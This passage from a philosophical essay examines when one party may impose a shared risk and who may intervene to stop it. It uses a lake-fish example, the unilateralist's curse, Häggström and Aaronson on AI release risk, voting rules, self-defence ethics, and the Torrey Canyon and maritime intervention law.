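The same point limits what the nine towns can get from the argument. If a lake board could demand the town's trial results, hear objections and fine it for carelessness, the town would no longer be acting at will, but the fish would be as dangerous as before. A complaint about domination therefore supports creating the board but doesn't settle whether 2% is too much.

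### Unchecked power to override

Maheshwari and Nyholm write about people who impose risks, but their tests can also be applied to those who would stop them. Suppose the nine towns could halt any project in the tenth whenever they liked, without giving a reason or facing a penalty for a mistake. They would hold power over the tenth town at will and with impunity, and it would depend on their goodwill for everything it built. Its people might start voting with their neighbours on other matters to protect their projects.

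A veto for every household would have a similar defect. Any household could block the fish out of spite, or sell its consent for a share of everyone else's gain. Requiring universal consent would prevent anyone from imposing a risk on others, but it would also create a form of domination by giving each household unchecked power over the other 9,999.

Overriding a town is not necessarily as bad as imposing the risk, because a halted town can try again next year, while the loss of a fishery is permanent. Stopping one release for stated reasons is also very different from having the power to stop anything. If the nine towns must say what danger they see, apply the same standard to their own fish and answer to someone else when they are wrong, the acting town may be overruled without being dominated. The duty to compensate that Nozick favoured would also serve as a check, because the nine towns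 could not override with impunity if they had to pay for it.

### The taxi at the bridge

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) applies to AI the idea that people should be asked before they are put at risk. He imagines that you are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. The driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. You would naturally decline.

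Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then about to decide whether to release GPT-5. He admits that the cases differ in three ways. The passengers know the odds, whereas nobody has a reliable probability for an AI catastrophe. A new model could do far more good than saving five minutes, but eight billion lives would be at stake instead of four. The driver also asked the passengers, whereas Altman had not asked the people he would put at risk. Häggström thinks all three differences give Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has.

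How much risk a person could reasonably accept depends partly on what they stand to gain. No taxi passenger would risk death to save five minutes, but one with a burst appendix might tell the driver to jump. Someone with an illness that a better AI model might help to cure could reasonably accept a risk that a healthy person would refuse. Consent also looks easy in the taxi example, because three people can settle the matter in one short conversation.

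Häggström argues that Altman needs democratic consent, not the consent of every individual. He accepts that giving each person a veto would halt technological progress, and he follows Hansson in denying that anything less is informed consent, since people couldn't opt out. Democratic consent would require elections centred on the risks of AI and an electorate that understood those risks, and he says the world has neither. He thinks this consent is necessary even if nothing goes catastrophically wrong, because success would still upend the labour market and transform the rest of society.

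Voters who lose such an election would be exposed to the risk without having agreed to it, so democratic consent doesn't meet the demand that nobody put others at risk without their consent. It better answers the complaint about domination, because developers would have to act within limits that other people had set and could change. Much depends on who gets to vote, since most of the people at risk live outside any one country. Elections are also years apart, and developers release models much more often, so voters could probably approve a general rule about releases but not each release.

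A ban would also have to be justified to the people who want the technology. In a February 2023 blog post, *Should GPT exist?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson notes that nobody gave earlier inventors permission to unleash the printing press or electric power. He also asks what right anyone would have to take language models away now that the world has started using them.

### Thirty-five releases

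In his post, Aaronson also defines a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest chance of existential catastrophe she would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He admits that his own might be as high as 2%. Häggström uses this number to show how small risks build up, and warns against applying such a figure to one release at a time. If 2% were acceptable for GPT-5, it would presumably be acceptable for GPT-6, GPT-7 and each new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. He writes that after a few dozen releases, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive.

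The calculation is the same as for the ten stocked ponds. If each release carries an independent 2% chance of catastrophe, the chance of n releases without a catastrophe is 0.98ⁿ. The table compares this with a risk of 0.1% per release.

| Releases | Chance of survival at 2% each | Chance of survival at 0.1% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.0% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 81.7% | 99.0% |
| 34 | 50.3% | 96.7% |
| 35 | 49.3% | 96.6% |
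| 100 | 13.3% | 90.5% |

Survival becomes less likely than not at the 35th release. Keeping the total risk of 35 releases to 2% would require limiting the risk of each to about 0.058%, or 1 in 1,700.

These figures assume that the risks are independent, but they may not be. If there is a 2% chance that models of a certain kind are all uncontrollable, and otherwise they are all safe, the first release would show which is true, and the total risk would stay at 2% however many followed. Real releases probably fall between these two cases. A safe release is some evidence that a similar model will be safe, but weaker evidence about a much more capable one, and the risk per release could rise as models improve.

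The 2% in this calculation is the risk Aaronson said he would accept for one enormous prize. He did not offer it as an estimate of how dangerous any release is, or as an allowance for each new product. Some readers took it as his estimate of the danger, and he corrected them in a second post, *Why am I not terrified of AI?* But in that post he also gave about 2% as his actual estimate of the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He put the chance that it would play a central part in saving humanity at about the same, or perhaps higher.

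Häggström assumes throughout his paper that AI could wipe out humanity. He thinks the current risk is well into double-digit percentages, but admits that others can contest this. He reasons that machines far more capable than people are possible, perhaps soon, though he regards the timing as open to reasonable debate. He also argues that such a machine may pursue other goals at people's expense unless developers deliberately align its goals with human values.

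Aaronson accepts that a brilliant machine could care only about making paperclips, but he doubts that this would happen easily, because learning has tended to improve people's aims as well as their abilities. He also thinks AI may plausibly remain a set of tools with no plans of their own. The comparison with people is suggestive at best, since they started out with human sympathies that a machine might lack. But Häggström's double-digit figure is also a judgement, because nobody has measured the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened.

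Because the figure is so uncertain, it matters who bears the burden of proof. Häggström wants developers to show before a release that the risk is small, and thinks they have so far failed to do so. Aaronson worries about excessive caution. He points to the anti-nuclear campaigners of the 1970s and 1980s, who were sure they were saving the world but, in his view, left it burning more coal and oil. People who share his low estimate of the risk could still want developers to answer to someone outside the company, since the objection to unchecked power doesn't depend on the risk's size.

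## The unilateralist's curse and deference to the group

Aaronson and Häggström disagree widely about how dangerous AI is, and AI companies may disagree just as much. If each company releases a model whenever it estimates that the danger is low enough, the most optimistic company decides for everybody, and its optimism may be a mistake.

When several actors can each take a step alone, someone takes it more often than is best, even if all of them mean well and none is reckless. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They assume that every actor wants to serve the common good and that the step is worth the same whoever takes it. Each actor judges that worth independently, with random errors that are as often too high as too low, and any one of them can take the step for all.

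In one imagined case, any of twenty nations could cool the earth by spraying sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth thinks the benefits outweigh the harms and sprays, which cools the whole planet. Something similar happened with rabbits in Australia. In the mid-nineteenth century the country had hardly any wild rabbits, though many people could have brought them there. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two for hunting, reportedly saying that a few rabbits could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

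Bostrom and colleagues are less sure whether it was a mistake to publish how the hydrogen bomb works, and say it may be too soon to judge. In the late 1970s probably only four governments knew the mechanism, and each had kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked it out and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy kept the public out of nuclear policy.

The term "unilateralist's curse" comes from the "winner's curse" in auctions. If bidders estimate an item's value independently, the one with the highest estimate wins, and she has probably overestimated it.

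### Ten towns with the same fish

The model behind the argument is short. Let V be the true value of the step, and suppose each of N actors sees V plus a random error. Write F(x) for the chance that an error is below x. If V is negative, an actor wrongly favours the step when its error is larger than −V, which has probability 1 − F(−V). The chance that at least one of the N actors makes this mistake is

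P = 1 − F(−V)ᴺ

Suppose the fish really has a 3% chance of destroying the fishery, so that releasing it loses each household 11.5 on average, and any of the ten towns could release it. The towns' estimates of that chance follow a bell curve centred on 3%, with a standard deviation of 0.56 percentage points. A town favours the release if its estimate falls below the break-even point of about 2.4%, which is one standard deviation below the true value. Each town has about a 16% chance of making that mistake. The chance that at least one of the ten makes it is 1 − 0.841¹⁰, or about 82%.

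If only one town had the fish, the lake would lose an average of about 18,000 from such mistakes. With ten towns able to act, it loses about 95,000, even though each town is just as careful. With four towns, the chance of a bad release is already about 50%.

Mistakes in the other direction don't make up for this. If the fish were a good bet by the same margin, the lake would lose the benefit only if all ten towns misjudged it, which would almost never happen. Because any one town can go ahead alone, the decision depends on the most favourable of the ten estimates, even though their average would probably be close to the truth.

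### When the towns share their mistakes

Towns around the same lake would probably read the same reports and consult the same biologists, so their errors would be correlated. If the correlation between any two towns' errors is 0.5, the chance of a bad release falls from 82% to about 54%, and at 0.9 it falls to about 30%. If all ten towns rely on a single biologist, they all make the same errors, so the chance is 16%, the same as for one town.

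But shared errors also weaken the case for listening to the majority. With the error rate used here, a town is 5.3 times as likely to refuse a bad release as to refuse an equally good one (84% against 16%). Starting from even odds, nine independent refusals and one approval would make the odds more than 600,000 to 1 that the release is bad. If the nine towns all got their figure from the same biologist, their refusals count as only one, and the acting town's approval brings the odds back to even. The vote is nine to one in both cases, so anyone who relies on the number of objectors has to find out how they reached their opinions.

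A town's refusal is evidence against the acting town's figure only if the refusal reflects a judgement about the fish. If a town accepts the figure and objects only out of caution, its objection gives the acting town no reason to think the figure is wrong.

### Three ways to defer

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which a well-meaning actor in this position should become less likely to act alone, enough that if everyone did the same, the curse would no longer make the group act too often. They describe three ways to do this.

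The simplest remedy is collective deliberation, in which the actors share their data and reasoning. If one town has tested the fish in tanks and another has records from a lake where the fish already lives, both can improve their estimates. But talking takes time, and an actor may not know who else could take the step. Sometimes the disputed step is sharing the information, as it would be if scientists accidentally made HIV spread through the air and had to decide whether to publish. People also often disagree even after hearing the same facts.

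A town that can't consult the others can still lower its own favourable estimate. Its choice matters only if no other town releases the fish, and in that case the other nine have probably judged the release to be bad, so its own estimate is probably too high. A bidder who understands the winner's curse bids less than her own estimate for the same reason. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the correction for a simple case in which steps are as likely to be good as bad and the actors' errors vary as much as the real values do. With two actors, each should go ahead only if the step looks good by at least 0.54 standard deviations, and with four actors, by at least one. For four towns at the lake, that would mean an estimated gain of about 11.5 per household. If there were only one town, it could act on any estimated gain above zero.

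*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* uses game theory to argue that the curse depends on the actors' failing to make this correction. If everyone followed their own estimate, any one of them would do better to treat the others' silence as a warning. But if everyone stayed silent whatever they thought, the silence would carry no information, and a favourable estimate would again be a good reason to act. One stable solution is for each actor with a favourable estimate to go ahead only some of the time. If ten towns each judge wrongly 16% of the time, and good and bad proposals are equally common and equally important, each town would act on a favourable estimate about 24% of the time. The chance of a bad release falls from 82% to 32%, but the towns now miss a good release 11% of the time. The post concludes that such actors still do far worse than they would by voting.

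People don't reliably correct for selection effects. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) compares theoretical predictions with the average bids in a laboratory experiment that Holt and Sherman published in 1994. In a version meant to produce the winner's curse, buyers bid 3.78 on average, when rational buyers would have bid about 3.00. In another version, where ignoring selection leads buyers to bid too little, they bid 0.74 on average instead of about 1.00. When there was no selection effect, their average of 2.03 was almost exactly right. Research cited in *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* suggests that companies bidding in American federal auctions do much better. But those companies bid repeatedly and can learn from overpaying, while a town that permanently introduces a species does so only once.

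The last approach is moral deference, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". The town may still believe that the fish is a good idea, but it leaves the decision to the group or to someone the group has chosen. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would help somewhat, by cutting the chance of a bad release from 82% to the 16% of a single judge. A majority vote does much better, since requiring six of the ten towns to approve cuts the chance to about 0.2%. When the actors can't hold a vote, each can imagine one and act only if it expects a majority in favour.

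Existing laws and customs can also discourage actors from acting alone, and actors can create a procedure where none exists. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, in which scientists join genetic material from different organisms. The pause lasted until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where scientists agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. National laws are less helpful when a step affects the whole world, because the country that judges the step most favourably is the most likely to allow it, so the unilateralist's curse applies to countries too.

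### From deferring to being stopped

The principle of conformity is advice to an actor about its own conduct. In another of the paper's examples, a sports team is planning a surprise party for its coach, and one player decides it would be more fun to tell the coach beforehand. The player should have deferred to his teammates, but they would not have been justified in locking him in the changing room to keep him quiet.

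*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas 2013), an earlier version of the paper, compares its rule with Raz's account of authority. Raz holds that one person normally has authority over another if the second would better follow the reasons that already apply to her by obeying than by using her own judgement. The acting town wants what is best for the lake, and a vote would serve that aim better than the town's own estimate, so on Raz's account the town should treat the vote as binding. This kind of authority does not by itself give anyone a right to use force. For example, a chess coach may have it over a pupil without being allowed to grab her hand and play the move.

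To justify force, the nine towns need a ground such as harm or a violation of rights, which the danger to the fishery can supply. The unilateralist's curse strengthens that ground because it gives them a reason to distrust the tenth town's estimate of the danger without accusing it of bad faith. Feinberg's legislator must estimate the probability of harm. She should hesitate to rely on the estimate of the one town that wants to go ahead, even if its biologists are as good as anyone's, because it wants to go ahead as a result of an unusually low estimate.

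The nine towns also have to show that they judge at least as well as the town they mean to stop. In the model, every actor is equally likely to err. But if the acting town has spent two years testing the fish and the others have only read about them, its estimate may be better than theirs combined. The nine therefore have good reason to demand the test results first. They must also have considered the release properly, because not having thought about it doesn't count as rejecting it.

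Some actors will not accept any group decision. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations that could each carry out a geoengineering project. Four agree to abide by a majority vote, while the fifth wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result. They suggest that it may be fair to exclude the fifth nation from the vote, because it won't make the same sacrifice as the others. But losing its vote wouldn't stop it, and they don't argue that the other four may use force. Whether force is justified would depend on how much damage the project could do and how much harm stopping it would cause.

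### An actor moved by profit

The principle of conformity applies to actors who are trying to serve the common good. Bostrom and colleagues note in the 2013 version of their paper that an actor that wants only profit can go wrong because its interests differ from everyone else's or because it overestimates what it stands to gain.

If clear water would also reopen the acting town's harbour, its households can gain on average from releasing the fish even though the lake as a whole loses. A selfish town would then release them even if it knew the exact odds. Correcting for the curse would not change its decision, because the town has made no error. The case for stopping it is the familiar one that it gains from a risk that mostly falls on others.

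Weitzman (2012), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, proposes a similar remedy without assuming good intentions. Geoengineering could be so cheap that a state that believes it is in danger could do it alone. He calls such a state a "free driver". In his model, requiring a supermajority of states to approve produces the best outcome for the states as a whole.

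Many companies probably fall between the well-meaning town and the selfish one. A developer may sincerely believe that its AI model will benefit the world but also expect to profit from it, and that expectation may make the benefits look larger. This bias is separate from the curse, which occurs even when estimates are as likely to be too low as too high, but it adds to the curse's effect. If the prospect of profit raises every town's estimate by half a standard deviation, each town wrongly favours the bad release about 31% of the time, and the chance that at least one does so rises from 82% to over 97%.

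Bias also makes a vote among the actors less trustworthy. Six or more of the ten towns would approve the bad release about 5% of the time with the bias, compared with 0.2% without it. Agreement among companies that would all profit from a looser rule is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among people with no financial stake in it.

### Too many vetoes

Now suppose that the release needs permission from ten bodies that judge it independently. Any of them can refuse, so the most pessimistic body decides the outcome. If the true value of releasing the fish is above zero by one standard deviation of the bodies' errors, each body wrongly objects about 16% of the time, and at least one blocks the release about 82% of the time.

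Bostrom and colleagues treat one member's power to block a group's action as the same curse in reverse. They illustrate it with the Norse myth of Baldr, a beloved god whom the underworld would release if everything in the world wept for him. Everything did except one giantess, so he stayed there. They also mention the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Some vetoes protect national interests, but others may come from an honest minority view of the common good. Davis (2020), in *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse*, applies the point to censorship. If any one member of a review board can suppress a blog post, the board has the same defect as a website where any one member can publish something harmful.

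The table compares different rules for ten towns, for a release that is bad or good by one standard deviation, with independent errors.

| Rule | Chance of allowing the bad release | Chance of losing the good release |
|---|---|---|
| Any one town may release | 82% | Almost zero |
| Any one may release, but each corrects for the others' silence | 32% | 11% |
| One town decides for all | 16% | 16% |
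| Six of the ten must approve | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| All ten must approve | Almost zero | 82% |

Choosing between these rules means comparing the harm done by the two mistakes. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) works out how many approvals a committee should require. A simple majority is best when good and bad projects balance out on average and members are as likely to accept a bad project as to reject a good one. If the projects are worse on average, or members are more likely to accept a bad one than to reject a good one, the committee should require more approvals.

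At the lake, each approval multiplies the odds that the release is good by 5.3, and each refusal divides them by 5.3. If good and bad proposals are equally common, six approvals and four refusals give odds of about 28 to 1. Those odds justify the release unless the harm from a bad release would be more than 28 times the benefit of a good one. If the harm would be 40 times the benefit, the towns should require seven approvals. They should require all ten only if it would be more than 600,000 times the benefit. Shared errors would weaken these odds and raise the number of approvals needed, but adding members who all rely on the same biologist would not help much.

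Vetoes can be especially harmful to new ideas. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, suggests that experts find it harder to explain what they know about an unfamiliar project, and that their biases may matter more. If a company's technical, marketing and financial departments can each reject such a project, few may survive. Giving one official all the power avoids multiple vetoes but makes the outcome depend on that official's ability. Sah argues that concentrated authority makes results more volatile, with excellent leaders doing more good and terrible ones more damage.

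The power to stop a release should therefore belong to a single group that votes, rather than to many bodies that can each veto it. Members should form their own opinions before hearing one another's. When the possible damage is severe and permanent, the group should require more than a bare majority to approve a release, since a blocked town can try again. But if the town can take the same proposal to ten such groups and needs only one to agree, the most optimistic group decides, which recreates the original problem.

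### Whether lone actors have done more harm than good

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks institutions often deal with the problem already. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should usually pass it on even if a computer screening suggests possible side effects, because later trials exist to catch them. Entrepreneurs should try ideas that most people expect to fail, since a market works by letting many try. In Sah's example, almost every major office-equipment company failed to see the potential of photocopying, and it was lucky that Xerox didn't need their approval. If Xerox had been wrong, though, the company itself would have borne most of the loss.

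Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where society has no such protection, particularly for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies. He gives future AI, though not the AI of 2016, as an example of all three. His argument implies that the nine towns have much less reason to intervene now if a later stage would catch the mistake, but there is no later stage once the fish are breeding in the lake.

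History poses a harder problem for the principle of conformity. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is not clear that following the principle would have made the past better, since much of what people now regard as progress came from people whose contemporaries opposed them. In the 2013 version, they admit that the principle could imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, and they call this embarrassing. They offer several replies. People may remember the successes of lone actors better than their failures. Past societies may have been so deferential that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independence. Or humanity may have been lucky, if the many separate gambles on science amounted to one large gamble that happened to turn out well.

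Hornbein (2020), in *The unilateralist's "curse" is mostly good*, thinks the benefits of acting alone are far larger than the harms in most areas. He cites Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery; Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis; and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. He argues that people already face plenty of pressure to conform, including loyalty to friends and the threat of prison, and that anyone who wants to stop an action should point to a specific harm.

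Hornbein's demand for a specific harm is reasonable, and the nine towns can meet it. His examples are less convincing as evidence about the lake. Tubman and Schindler opposed people who had no interest in the good of their victims, so the assumption of shared aims does not hold in their cases. One reply to Hornbein makes the same objection about Galileo and the Church. Semmelweis's proposal was easy to try and to abandon. Other replies argue that technology increasingly lets one person's mistake have permanent effects everywhere, which would make the historical average a poor guide to such cases.

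*Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017) raises the possibility that people's ordinary tendency to follow the group already offsets the curse, in which case a deliberate rule of conformity would make them too cautious. This might be true of a scientist who fears her colleagues' disapproval. It seems less likely for a company whose competitors are about to release similar products, since the pressure to keep up with them encourages it to release its own.

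Deference can also protect a group that should not have its way. In the 2013 version, Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a criminal cartel that any of its bosses could destroy by leaving. Society is better off if each boss acts on his own judgement. They raise a similar worry about the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American study of the Vietnam War. Most officials with access to the papers presumably thought they should stay secret, so a vote among those able to leak them would have gone against him. They suggest that a vote including outsiders might have gone in his favour.

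## Who may intervene and on what conditions

A vote among the ten towns can show that a release is probably a mistake, and the danger to the fishery gives the other nine grounds for stopping it. But neither the vote nor the danger settles who may stop it. A hatchery could refuse to sell the fish, a judge could forbid the release, three fishermen could burn the boat at its mooring, or a country at the mouth of the river could send soldiers. All of them would have the same grounds for acting, but hardly anyone would think they had an equal right to do so.

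Philosophers have studied the most violent version of this problem, in which someone must injure an attacker or let him kill his victim. Few disputes over shared resources involve that choice, but the tests that limit force against such an attacker should limit it at least as strictly against a town that puts a shared resource at risk.

### Defending someone else

In *Self-Defense*, the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1991) imagines that a man who hates you is chasing you round a meadow in a truck. You have an anti-tank gun, and you may blow up the truck unless shouting a threat would stop him. Thomson argues that he has no right that you not kill him, because he is about to violate your right that he not kill you. Philosophers say that such a person is liable to the harm.

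Suppose that a passer-by has the gun. The driver is just as liable as before, so the passer-by may fire too, although Thomson doesn't think he has to. She argues against the idea that victims have a special permission to save their own lives that strangers lack. If being in danger were enough to give someone this permission, she says, it would have no limit, and a starving prisoner would be allowed to eat a baby. But she accepts that outsiders can be "barging in" on fights that people should settle themselves, at least when nobody's life is at stake. A regional authority that banned the fish while the ten towns were still negotiating might deserve that complaint.

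Thomson would let you fire even if somebody had drugged the driver and he was therefore blameless. This matters at the lake, where the acting town means well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) describes stricter accounts. On one, people are liable only if they deserve blame for the threat, which would protect a town that had tested its fish carefully. On another, which Jeff McMahan and Michael Otsuka defend, people are liable if they knowingly did something risky and it turned out badly. A careful driver whose car goes out of control is then liable, because it is fairer for her to bear the harm from the risk she took than for the pedestrian to.

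People who are not liable may sometimes have to suffer harm for a greater good. In the standard example, an engineer turns a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a track where it kills one. That person keeps his right not to be harmed, so the good has to be much greater than the harm. Many people think he has a claim to compensation, though an attacker has none. If the acting town is not liable, the others may still stop it to prevent a much larger loss, but they should probably pay for what the ban costs it. Nozick argued for a similar duty to compensate on different grounds.

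Cécile Fabre argues that the right to use defensive force belongs first to the victim, who must transfer it before anyone else may use it. This condition is harder to apply when there are many victims. If a man is beating his five adult children and four of them refuse help, most people would still want to protect the fifth, and Helen Frowe and others conclude that one willing victim is enough to permit intervention. Jonathan Parry would not count the benefit to those who refuse help when judging whether the force is proportionate.

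Parry's and Frowe's views could lead to different decisions at the lake. At a 2% chance of failure, 2,250 river households face a combined expected loss of 90,000. Suppose an official can protect them only by closing a road, which would cost blameless hauliers 30,000. If every household wants protection, the benefit is three times the cost. If 1,800 of them would rather accept the risk, Parry would count only the other 450. Their expected loss is 18,000, which is less than the cost to the hauliers, so the official would have to leave the road open. On Frowe's view, the official could probably still close it.

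Third parties may have a duty to step in. Fabre has argued that they must defend innocent people from culpable attackers, provided the rescue doesn't require too great a sacrifice, and Frowe thinks the duty extends to cases like the trolley problem. Brownlee (2020), in *Acting Defensively for the Sake of Our Attacker*, argues that if non-debilitating force would stop an unjustified attack, we have a duty to use it for the attacker's sake as well as the victim's, unless stronger reasons count against it. Mill would not accept the attacker's own good as a reason for coercion, so at the lake it could only be an additional reason to intervene, alongside the danger to other people.

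### When the threat is only probable

In all these examples, the victim will certainly suffer unless somebody acts, whereas at the lake nobody knows the facts yet. Thomson explicitly leaves open what people may do when the harm is only more or less probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most of the debate concerns what is permissible given the actual facts.

This makes it doubtful whether the acting town is liable at all. If the fish would do no damage, the town is about to harm nobody, and someone who burns its boat resembles a homeowner in one of McMahan's examples. The homeowner has heard that a murderer is on the loose. When the murderer's innocent twin rings her doorbell because his car has broken down, she mistakes him for the murderer and aims a shotgun at him. She is not to blame for her mistake, but on McMahan's account she is the one liable to defensive harm.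 At a 2% chance of failure, people who burned every such boat would burn 49 that posed no danger for each fishery they saved, so they would be gambling with other people's property much as the town is gambling with their lake.

One reply, suggested by Oberdiek's account of lost options, is that the town wrongs the others by imposing the risk, whether or not harm follows. The town would then be liable to force in all 50 cases, but only to a little. Thomson holds that more force is permissible when the threatened right is more stringent, which is why nobody may kill a thief to save a hat. A right against a 2% chance of losing 2,000 is presumably much less stringent than a right to life.

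Proportionality compares the harm a defensive act does with the good it achieves, and both may be uncertain. Suppose burning the boat carries a 1% chance of killing a watchman asleep on board. That seems excessive against a 2% chance of losing a fishery. But suppose the fish carried a parasite that would kill ten people if the release went wrong. The fire would then prevent 0.2 expected deaths and cause 0.01, so it might be proportionate. Harm to people who are not liable must meet a stricter standard, which philosophers call wide proportionality. This standard probably protects the watchman, who took no part in the decision, but it may not protect the town council that ordered the release.

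Necessity requires defenders to choose the least harmful means that will work, giving less weight to harm to a liable person than to harm to anyone else. They must also consider how likely each option is to succeed. Killing an attacker counts as necessary if it has a 90% chance of saving the victim and breaking his arm has only a 10% chance, but perhaps not if breaking his arm has a 70% chance.

A better chance of success is worth less when the threat is unlikely. Say a court order would stop the release 85% of the time and a fire would stop it 95% of the time. The extra ten percentage points help only in the 2% of cases where the fish is harmful, so they reduce the chance of losing the fishery by only 0.2 percentage points. That reduction is worth 4 per household, or 36,000 across the nine towns, which is far too little to justify a 1% chance of killing the watchman.

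### Private force and lawful means

Even the fire that might prevent 0.2 deaths would be unnecessary if a court could act in time. Private people also have other lawful ways to try to stop a release. The hatchery can refuse to sell the fish, a haulage company can refuse to carry them, and newspapers can publish the town's trial results and embarrass its council. These means need less justification than force because they mostly consist of things people already have a right to do. They can still go wrong, for example when only one hatchery sells the fish and its refusal amounts to a veto that nobody can appeal.

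People who share a resource can ask a court to stop someone from endangering it, but the court may require more than a small probability of harm. In *Fletcher v. Bealey*, an English case of 1885, a paper maker asked the court to stop chemical manufacturers from piling up waste near the river he used. Nothing had leaked into the water. The judge held that a claimant who has suffered no damage must prove that the danger is imminent and that any damage would be very substantial. He refused the order because the manufacturers might still find a way to keep the waste out of the river, but he left the paper maker free to sue again.

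A judge who followed that rule might well refuse to stop the fish at 2%. The objectors could then appeal or press for a permit system, but losing in court would not entitle them to burn the boat. Even when its decision is disappointing, a court has advantages over the three fishermen because it hears both sides, applies the same rule to all ten towns, and must give reasons that a higher court can reject. If anyone who feared the fish could use force, the most frightened person on the lake would decide for everybody. The fishermen might also be tempted to punish the town, and Thomson asks what business a private person has handing out punishment.

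Philosophers disagree about whether unnecessary force wrongs its target. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McMahan thinks attackers are liable only to necessary harm, so someone who uses more than that wrongs them. Frowe has defended the view that an attacker can be liable to proportionate harm even if a milder means was available. On this view, using the harsher means is still impermissible but may not wrong the attacker. At the lake, this disagreement could affect whether the town has a claim for its boat, but neither view would permit the fire.

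Private force is easier to defend when there is no time to call anyone. A bystander may take the keys from a drunk man who is starting his car, or grab a crate of fish that is tipping over the side of a boat. In both cases the force is slight and gives a public authority time to decide what happens next.

### The *Torrey Canyon*

Countries have no police force above them, so they are often in the position of the passer-by with the gun. Any country might one day intervene or have others intervene against its ship, so the rules countries have accepted are useful evidence of which conditions seem fair from both sides, though they don't prove what is morally right.

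On 18 March 1967 the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian-registered tanker carrying nearly 120,000 tons of crude oil, ran onto a reef between Land's End and the Isles of Scilly. It lay outside British territorial waters, where Britain had no general right to interfere with a foreign ship. A Dutch salvage team tried to refloat it, and one of the team died in an explosion. The hull broke apart eight days after the grounding. British aircraft bombed the wreck from 28 to 30 March to burn the oil still inside. A great deal had already escaped, and it fouled beaches in Cornwall and later in Brittany.

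Britain offered no legal justification for the bombing. According to the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, the government stressed the extreme danger and said it had tried everything else first. No state protested. During the clean-up, workers sprayed thousands of tons of detergent on the oil, and in 1968 the Marine Biological Association reported that the detergent had done more damage to shore life than the oil had.

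In November 1969, a conference in Brussels adopted a treaty usually called the Intervention Convention. Article I lets a coastal state take measures on the high seas against a "grave and imminent danger" of oil pollution to its coast or related interests, such as fishing and tourism. The danger must follow a maritime casualty, such as a collision or stranding, that may reasonably be expected to have "major harmful consequences".

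Under Article III, the state must first consult the other states affected, especially the one where the ship is registered. It must also notify people whose interests its plans are likely to affect, such as the ship's owner, and take their views into account. In cases of extreme urgency it may act without consulting or notifying anyone, but it must then promptly report what it has done.

Article V requires intervention to be necessary and proportionate. The state may do no more than is reasonably necessary, and it must stop once the danger has passed. To judge what is proportionate, it must consider how extensive and how probable the damage would be if it did nothing, how likely its measures are to work, and what damage the measures themselves may cause. Considering that last question could have made officials think more carefully about using the detergent. Philosophers apply much the same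 tests to self-defence, including the probabilities.

Under Article VI, a state that breaches the Convention must pay for the damage its excessive measures cause. It owes nothing for measures that were reasonably necessary, so a shipowner is in a worse position than the epileptic driver whom Nozick thought others should compensate. If the states can't settle a dispute, either side can take it to conciliation and then arbitration.

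### Accidents and plans

The Convention works for accidents partly because the actor has little left to lose. By the time a coastal state intervenes, the voyage has failed, and the owner of a wreck normally does not want the oil to spread. The bombs destroyed a ship that nobody could save. By contrast, banning the fish would deprive ten towns of a 98% chance of clear water, and the acting town denies that the danger is serious enough to justify that loss.

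Waiting until the danger is imminent also leaves less time to act in the case of the fish than in the case of a grounded ship. A ship on a reef may hold most of its oil for days, so a state that waits until the danger is obvious can still act. The fish pose no danger while they are in their tanks, so if the other nine towns had to wait for an imminent danger, they could act only while the boat was on its way.

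Hungary abandoned a joint project with Czechoslovakia to build dams on the Danube and argued that ecological necessity excused it from the treaty. In 1997 the International Court of Justice accepted that a distant peril can count as imminent if it is certain and inevitable, but it found that the perils Hungary described were uncertain and that Hungary had other ways of dealing with them. Under that test, a state that pleaded necessity against a 2% risk would almost certainly lose.

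The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm are better suited to planned acts. They apply to lawful activities, so a state can object without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. They cover activities with a high probability of causing significant harm and those with a low probability of causing disastrous harm. The fish probably belong in the second category.

Under these articles, the state where the activity takes place must assess the risk and require prior authorisation. If it finds a risk of significant harm to another country, it must share its assessment and wait up to six months for a reply before deciding. The two states then consult to find a fair balance, considering how important the activity is, whether safer methods exist and how willing the exposed state is to help pay for prevention. If they can't agree, the first state may still authorise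 the activity, but it must take the other's interests into account.

Under the Commission's articles, the exposed state gets information, a delay and a hearing, but no veto. This seems about right for two countries that honestly disagree over a 2% risk, but it offers little protection against a government that has already decided to proceed. The articles are not a binding treaty, although they partly reflect existing law. They cover only harm within other states' territory or jurisdiction, so they would not apply to damage to the high seas alone.

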